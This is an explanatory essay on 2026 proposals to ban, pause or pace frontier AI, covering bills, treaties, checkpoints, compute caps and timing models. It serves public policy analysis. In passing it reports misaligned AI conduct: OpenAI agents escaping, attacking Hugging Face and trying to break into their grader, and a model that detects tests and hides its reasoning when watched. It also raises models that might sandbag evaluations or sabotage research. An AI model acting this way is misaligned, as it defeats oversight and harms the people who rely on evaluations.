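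Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. In a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders rejects a mere slowdown, saying that near a cliff "you don’t just ease up on the gas pedal.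 You hit the brakes."

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, said that the most likely result of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would halt | For how long | What would end the halt |
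|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | Training above a compute limit, and research towards superintelligence, worldwide | Possibly decades | A record of success in alignment research, consensus on its methods, controls on misuse and spread, and a globally monitored development project |
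| Plan A (July 2026) | Frontier research, by agreement between the US and China | A couple of years, then limited development, with superintelligence in 2040 | Safeguards that the industry builds during the pause |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Superintelligence, systems with "precursor" traits, and development of advanced AI, in the US | The ban is permanent; the pause has no fixed length | For the pause, a working federal department with rules and model reviews |

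The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end when an agency was ready, regardless of what researchers had learned about alignment by then. A new department might write weak rules within a year, and frontier training would resume with alignment still unsolved. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving the department half-staffed. MIRI's conditions concern the danger itself, so they are a better guide to safety, but it is much harder to judge whether they have been met.

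The bill also starts with the United States alone. Casar defends this in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) by arguing that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so American rules and export controls would slow both countries. He is describing distillation, so an American halt could slow Chinese companies while they were behind, but not once they had caught up.

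### How a halt could end

Before governments sign an agreement, they will want to know how they can get out of it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that caps training computation and distinguishes two ways of loosening it. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap and moves the treaty into its next phase. A termination condition is the special case that ends the treaty.

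The right condition for relaxing the treaty depends on its purpose. Progress in alignment would be a reason to relax a treaty meant to prevent loss of control, but not one meant to prevent mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in a halt also appealing to people who worry about unemployment or war but not about misaligned AI. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble, but its members might never agree that the halt had achieved its purpose.

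Under international law, a treaty with no terms for ending it generally binds its members until they all consent to end it, so one government could keep a halt on frontier training in force after the danger had passed. A government that sees no lawful way out may also break the treaty, especially since its view of AI could change within months. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified when success would end it. Their exit terms mostly covered members who want to leave early. The United States used such terms to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used them to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members do not accept that it validly left.

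Finke judges possible conditions for ending the halt mainly by how well they track the real risk, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily everyone can check them, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. An expiry date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but it barely tracks the risk, and developers who expected the treaty to lapse could use its last years to prepare for a burst of training. Ending the halt after a period without AI accidents would also be easy to check, but someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause accidents on purpose, and an accident-free period under restrictions is weak evidence about what would happen without them. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify, and companies would spend heavily on meeting the letter of any such test.

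Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one. Finke models the treaty on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to study the problem before they agreed on specific cuts. Finke's treaty would instead set limits from the first day and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

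This plan makes it easier for governments to join, but the treaty could expire with nothing solved. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. They would write the agreement for a long halt and let leaders shorten it later. Finke worries more that governments will refuse to sign or will cheat, while MIRI worries more that they will end the halt too soon. Sanders's separate data centre bill is an extreme version of MIRI's approach. Its text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would continue the halt until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. A deadlocked Congress could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, even if AI had become safe.

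### Whether anyone could show that it was safe

Conditions such as MIRI's may be impossible to meet. Scher and colleagues want several years of success in solving alignment problems, but they also think the hardest problems will appear only in systems too dangerous to build. That success would have to come from weaker models, which by their own argument are a poor guide to stronger ones.

Narrow tests have the same difficulty. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. They often succeeded on single tasks, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for raising the cap, governments would have raised it in reliance on a defence that failed within days of public testing.

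One reply is that the halt's supporters have asked for consensus, not proof, and scientists often reach consensus on imperfect evidence. Another is that the rules could be relaxed in stages. In *What's in a Pause?*, the forum writer Davidmanheim (2023) proposed a moratorium with no end date that experts would lift for one type of system at a time as they became confident about it, though he admitted it was unclear how developers would demonstrate safety. This approach works well for a specialised medical model. It is less convincing for general models, because each increase in the cap would mean another training run with unpredictable results, which the halt was meant to avoid.

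Some supporters would accept the objection and say that if nobody can ever show that superintelligence is safe, nobody should ever build it. This position is consistent, but people who hold it can no longer claim that stopping too early only causes some delay.

### Whether the bill would ban existing models

Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence to include systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some chatbots arguably met that definition already. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they had narrowed the definition to systems that exceed people in most domains.

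The bill also covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. It would be illegal to develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. The first trait listed is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Del Schlangen points out in Reason that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as automating research to build smarter AI. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw products that people already use. Its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

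When Casar presented the bill in September, two months before Schlangen's article, he said that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That doesn't answer Schlangen's complaint, which concerns the most capable general models. The sponsors' summary contains a better response. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model instead of withdrawing it. But running AI experiments largely requires the same skill at writing and testing code that many customers pay for, so it may be impossible to remove one ability and keep the other.

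If so, the bill goes further than what people usually mean by a moratorium, because customers might lose Model 5 as well as never getting Model 6. A law against using models for recursive self-improvement could avoid this by regulating what companies do with a model instead of what the model can do. In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, but when an interviewer asked how it would work, he referred back to the definitions in the larger bill.

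### The reply to "unrealistic"

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign their proposed agreement. They argue that political will depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and that those beliefs can change. When they do, there may be little time left to act, so leaders will need a text and a means of inspection that already exist. The paper therefore starts with less demanding steps, such as openness between governments and trust-building measures, and adds restrictions as support grows. Casar makes a similar case for domestic rules, which he called "the best way to show we are serious about getting to a deal" in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

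Sanders answers the same charge by pointing out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev distrusted each other and still reached a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s. The example shows that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. But both leaders already had nuclear weapons and knew their effects, whereas many politicians, including President Trump, do not accept that superintelligence is dangerous. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government would encourage it.

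Semafor's reviewer thought Plan A read like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. A reader who admired the plan wrote on the AI Futures Project's page that the scenario assumes politicians will see AI as its authors do by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that a frightened government would take over the AI companies. An event that made a halt politically possible could just as easily lead to a takeover, and a government that owned the leading laboratories might prefer to keep training.

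Preparation can improve the odds even if nobody knows what the event will be. In 2023 Davidmanheim compared it to fitting a sprinkler system while people still disagree about whether there is a fire. He wanted every country to immediately pass a law that would take effect in 2025 and ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Governments created no such regulator, and 2025 passed without the ban. Even preparation requires some of the political will it is meant to make up for.

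## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Dario Amodei argues for pacing frontier development instead of halting it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense because researchers could have done little with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study real failures. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.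 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he sees for the time, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and longer testing.

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that AI development had to slow. The first was much faster progress in AI since about the summer, mainly because models now help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though code volume is a crude measure of research progress. The second was the July accident at OpenAI, in which escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned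 swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would agree with Amodei that weak models teach researchers little about strong ones, but they disagree with him about whether today's models are strong enough to learn from. His comparison with bacteria doesn't settle this, because a critic in 2028 could make the same comparison about the models of 2026.

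Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing this, he writes, it would stop. His first reason also limits how far American companies can slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that restricting American companies would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, twice MIRI's figure. Even on the longer estimate, the United States acting alone could gain only about the minimum that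 Amodei asks for.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on the pace of AI development, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

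Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who would go further, thinks the careful wording allowed so many people to sign. Employees could sign while disagreeing about how severe the danger was and whether it was time to intervene. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies want a way to slow development, but they do not show how many would use it now.

The AI Futures Project's own staff also disagree about how much it would help to slow development aggressively today. Some think it would clearly help, while others expect it to help a little or not at all. They agree that an aggressive slowdown should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, they all want small trials so that companies and officials learn how to slow development.

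### Checkpoints

A checkpoint lets a company go beyond a stated level of capability only after it has met the safety requirements for that level. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate. The company would need specified alignment certificates before developing the model further or releasing it. Checkpoints resemble the conditional pauses in companies' frontier safety frameworks, except that every company would face the same threshold and outsiders could enforce it.

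OpenAI wants checkpoints of this kind. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned one. The limit could rise as safety methods improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold. The first would mainly require that people can monitor what the model is doing.

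OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining, so a company could stay on the permitted side of the threshold and still make its model much more capable in post-training. OpenAI wants other tests as well for this reason.

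Those tests can fail if the model recognises them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. A model that behaves well only under observation could pass a checkpoint it should fail. A company might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the model on the tested tasks and seeing whether a hidden ability appears.

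Somebody also has to decide whether a company has passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. OpenAI's later proposal does not specify what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Limits on compute

A ceiling on compute limits what goes into a model, which is easier to measure than what the model can do. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the forum writer felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on all the computation a company uses for research and development, with a tax below the cap that rises with use. A separate cap on single training runs would guard against evasion. Felipecalerof prefers a complete pause less than a ceiling that rises at an adjustable rate, because nobody knows when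 the critical period will come. A pause that came too early would freeze research before it could do the most good and prevent people from learning when the danger was near.

The regulator would set the ceiling on training computation and count the chips and the hours they run. A company could evade the ceiling by using chips the regulator did not know about, but it could also make progress legally through better training methods. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, as MIRI estimates, after two years under an unchanged ceiling a company could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. A ceiling that rises on a schedule might therefore slow progress very little, and one meant to hold capabilities steady would have to fall.

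The AI Futures Project would regulate how companies divide their compute. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring companies to use 100% to serve customers would amount to a pause. Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check how companies use their compute.

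The proposal would forbid two ways of getting around the customers' share. A company could otherwise have an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, or it could train new models on records of customers' conversations.

The safety share is harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share to improve its models would then be funding research that its rivals could also use. But companies might avoid testing their most advanced methods if they had to publish them, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would therefore start the share at about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

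### A wait before new models do AI research

Amodei proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Companies have long used AI for small parts of AI research, such as writing code that filters training data, so a law against any such use would forbid much harmless work. A waiting period would instead restrict models by age. For an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

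Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Suppose the company finished training Model 6 on 1 June. Staff working on alignment, safety and security could use it at once, but the researchers building Model 7 would have to keep using Model 5 until 15 June. Under the proposed law, they would wait until 31 July or 30 August. If customers got Model 6 in the middle of August, a 90-day wait would let the public see what it could do before it sped up any research. Work on Model 7 would continue with Model 5 during the wait, so Model 7 would be delayed by less than the full wait.

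A fixed wait also slows development more as development speeds up. If a new model takes six months to build, 14 days is less than a tenth of that time. If AI cuts the time to one month, the same wait is nearly half of it. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose such a rule, because if they are right, it will slow companies only a little.

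The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer lag, perhaps nine months. This lag would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or pass its aims on to its successor. Auditors would examine what models were doing inside the company and decide whether that work counted as AI research.

A company could get around a wait in at least two ways. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its model in many small steps and claim that none was significant. It might also describe ordinary research as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that under the 14-day rule Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Even an honest company would have difficulty telling the two kinds of work apart, since a program that Model 6 writes to monitor experiments may also make them run faster. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions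 if they proved too easy to abuse.

### A cap on assessed risk

Compute and waiting times matter only because they affect the danger, so the AI Futures Project would eventually like to limit the danger directly. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit.

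To illustrate this, the group assumes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of AI takeover along the way. It also assumes that regulation could lower that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it converts the 40% into a limit of roughly 1% takeover risk per company per month. Over 18 months, three companies at that limit would together run a risk of about 42%. But the policy is meant to lengthen the transition, and over 30 months the same monthly risk would add up to about 60%. The monthly limit would therefore have to fall as development slowed.

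The group admits that this limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Unlike a limit on compute, a risk cap would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. But a risk cap relies on judgement, and bias in an estimate would be hard to prove. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, December 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that limits on research compute are more promising for now than blocking models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards.

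### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is less sure that anyone should slow development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Incentives would then lead a company that crossed that threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to other work, such as making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company would do as much work as before, and its customers might benefit.

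The think tank is cautious because the evidence is mixed. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, an earlier post by Fist and Khan, describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. Fist and Khan say such results do not show when AI will fully automate research. They therefore want measures that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless, such as more openness about what companies are automating and better technology for checking agreements. They also fear that without preparation, a public backlash will produce cruder measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

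Their plan depends on telling risky research from safe research, which the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult. A company could keep the incentive payments and change only the names of its projects.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
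2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee check that a company's safety practices are adequate and work as it describes.
4. **A speed limit.** The wait of 60 to 90 days applies before a new model can help build later ones.
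5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law either limits the compute that companies devote to new capabilities or blocks models that pass a threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

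Companies may not be free to agree on these rules privately, which is one reason to put them in a law. American competition law treats a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement that way. Companies would be legally safer if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would still be racing each other. Amodei therefore says that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. Altman replied in September that companies should not wait for either before strengthening their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

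### Objections to pacing

People who want a halt think pacing is far too weak. Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz calls the "top" of this race "still woefully inadequate", and complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. His group estimates that even the proposed legal wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

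Supporters can reply that an agency could lengthen the wait, and Lifland agrees that even 14 days is useful practice. These points support pacing as a first step, but they do not answer Lifland's main point, because Amodei has not shown that a year or two would be enough.

Other critics distrust the people proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead might well welcome a rule that made it harder for rivals to catch up. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Before the September essay, when Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did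 not think the call was genuine.

A proposal can be good even if it benefits the person who makes it, and Amodei's would also let the government block Anthropic's models. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. But some of this lobbying was private. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

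Karpf has a better objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who Karpf argues are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The September essay committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators but gave them no such power. The November principles would partly meet the objection by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model, but only if Congress passes them.

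The remaining complaint is that "pacing" has no clear meaning. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea to a pause. Altman calls OpenAI's proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. A threshold chosen today might be wrong within months, but Congress could set an initial one and a date for reviewing it. Amodei has proposed an initial number only for the waiting period, which a regulator could check against a calendar. His fifth principle depends on thresholds that an agency has yet to set, so no company can violate it until then.

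## The case against stopping or slowing

Halting or slowing AI development would delay any good the next models could do. Opponents think this delay would do more harm than good. Some also think that holding back would make AI more dangerous, or would give too much power to whoever enforced the restrictions. These objections would apply even if governments could agree on a halt and enforce it.

### The benefits forgone

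About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that more capable AI would eventually prevent one death in ten. If a halt delayed that by a year, about six million people would die who could otherwise have lived longer.

People who want a slowdown also take this argument seriously. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

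The illustration assumes that if laboratory research is delayed by a year, patients get new treatments a year later. But new treatments also have to pass clinical trials and reach patients. If trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, a pause in training might delay cures by much less than the length of the pause. If discovery is the bottleneck, a one-year pause delays every later step by a year.

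### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

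Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After one year the risk is 45%, while 2.5% of people have died of other causes, so the wait was worth it. Each further year removes a tenth of a smaller risk and therefore gains less. The best wait, t, is

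t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, 0.5. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). The risk decays at rate r, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. The answer is 9.4 years.

By then the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by about two percentage points, but about two in every hundred people who could have benefited from the launch would die of ordinary causes that year, so waiting longer gains nothing. About a fifth of the people alive at the start have already died. Even so, the average person at the start can expect about 910 more years under this plan, compared with 700 if the launch were immediate.

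*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other assumptions:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

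In the most startling entry, launching immediately is optimal under the model despite a 50% risk that everyone dies. Safety improves by 1% a year in that case, so waiting reduces the risk very little.

That result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, the only reason to hurry is the chance that something else wipes out humanity during the wait, not the ordinary deaths in that time. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) calls for waiting until a further year's gain in safety falls to the level of a year's background risk, meaning the risk from those other causes. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen here for illustration, the best wait in the worked case would grow from 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 1%. Binder was surprised that risks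 of even a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people should accept higher risks.

Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely, but his new paper leaves that side of the question for later work. A defender of the paper could argue that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But most people would probably care about the end of humanity for reasons beyond the years of life they would lose themselves, and his model leaves out those reasons.

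In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch than younger people, because they are more likely to die before it happens. Häggström's objection is partly about the odds, which the model takes as given.

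The paper does support a pause between building the dangerous system and releasing it widely, as part of an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest at that point because researchers can study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 50%, the best plan would skip five years of earlier development and then pause for 1.3 years before release.

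Scher and colleagues at MIRI would say that a pause at that stage comes too late. Another difficulty is that the pause Bostrom's model recommends is longer than the leading company's lead, which he puts at a few months. He prefers that the company use up this lead on safety work, because that needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Governments or an agreement among rivals would have to provide the rest of the pause, and he thinks either could go badly wrong. He does not claim that the calculation settles any policy.

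### What existing models could still deliver

The main answer to the argument from lost benefits is that people have hardly begun to use existing models. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Amodei said companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. If he is right, these models could yield ten to twenty times as much value as they do now, even if nobody trained a better one.

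His figure is a guess made on stage by someone arguing for a slowdown, though it fits the view that hospitals and firms take years to change how they work. It also concerns the value companies get from AI. If ten times as many firms use a model to draft contracts, they may grow richer without bringing a cure for Alzheimer's any closer. Some cures may need discoveries that only a more capable system can make, and someone who is 85 cannot wait decades for a halt to end.

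A strict halt could also block some of the work needed to realise this unused value. Adapting a general model to drug discovery may require more training, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods. The Sanders and Casar bill might even take some existing models away. Amodei's answer therefore works well for pacing or a short pause, but much less well for a halt that lasts a generation.

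### How a pause could make AI more dangerous

In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, for three reasons.

Belrose's first objection to a pause was that alignment researchers would have only weak models to study. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they test it and correct the faults they find. Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, worked mostly on theory and made little progress. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

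This reason is much weaker now, because a halt in December 2026 would leave researchers with today's models, which Amodei calls an almost endless "gold mine" for alignment research. It still partly holds, since some faults may appear only in more capable models. People who want a halt agree, but see this as a reason not to build those models.

Belrose was also optimistic about training itself. Training adjusts every connection in the network to improve its score, so it should tend to remove a secret plan that doesn't help the score. But an attack on the grader, of the kind OpenAI's escaped agents attempted, can raise the score, so training might reward it.

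Belrose's second reason was that capability could jump suddenly after a pause if chips kept improving. When models improve gradually, developers can use one they have tested to help check the next. A jump would leave them with a system far beyond anything they had tested and little time to correct it. The argument depends on progress being gradual without a pause. If AI research is already speeding up as Amodei describes, continuing could produce the same kind of jump, and would have much less of an advantage over pausing than it seemed to have in 2023. Governments could shrink the jump after a pause by also restricting chips and research, but they would need much wider powers.

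The third reason was that work would move to places where developers were less careful. Belrose expected companies in pausing countries to train models secretly on rented computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries that had not paused, which would invest heavily to get ahead. This argument doesn't depend on what models could do in 2023, so it is still a strong objection to a halt by one country or a few.

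Davidmanheim, writing in the same online debate, agreed that a halt by a single company or country would favour the least responsible developers. He also rejected an immediate temporary pause, because nobody could monitor it. He wanted many countries to agree to a moratorium that would leave current systems in use and allow safety research that did not involve building dangerous systems. This proposal would largely address the worry about work moving abroad if enough countries joined, but would only partly address the worry about weak models, since researchers could not study anything the moratorium forbade. Belrose doubted that such an agreement was possible and thought that, even if it were, the power needed to enforce it would make it harmful.

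More recent opponents of a pause argue from experience. Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, write that people can design institutions only for technology they understand, and that this understanding comes from building and deploying it. They say that safety improved through deployment while predictions of catastrophe failed. That is a fair point against anyone who expected disaster from the models of 2023. It is weaker evidence about more capable models, because the behavior of models incapable of causing a catastrophe does not show how a model capable of causing one would behave.

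The Cato Institute (2026) takes the danger of losing control seriously, but responds to the escape of OpenAI's agents by urging developers to build better test environments instead of pausing. It also warns that cyber defenders would lose their technological lead during a pause, because criminals with weaker models could catch up once the best models stopped improving. But defenders could spend the same months using the best existing models to repair software, without a stronger attacker appearing in the meantime. Whether a pause would help or hurt them depends on how fast they make repairs.

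### Whether customers will punish unsafe products

Other opponents of a slowdown agree that AI must be safe but think companies will make it safe without being required to. "We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at Dreamforce on 15 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He regards safety as a problem for engineers (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"*). According to Under30CEO, he reasons that models are complicated but ordinary software, that engineers already have the tools to control them, and that a company that ships an unsafe product loses customers.

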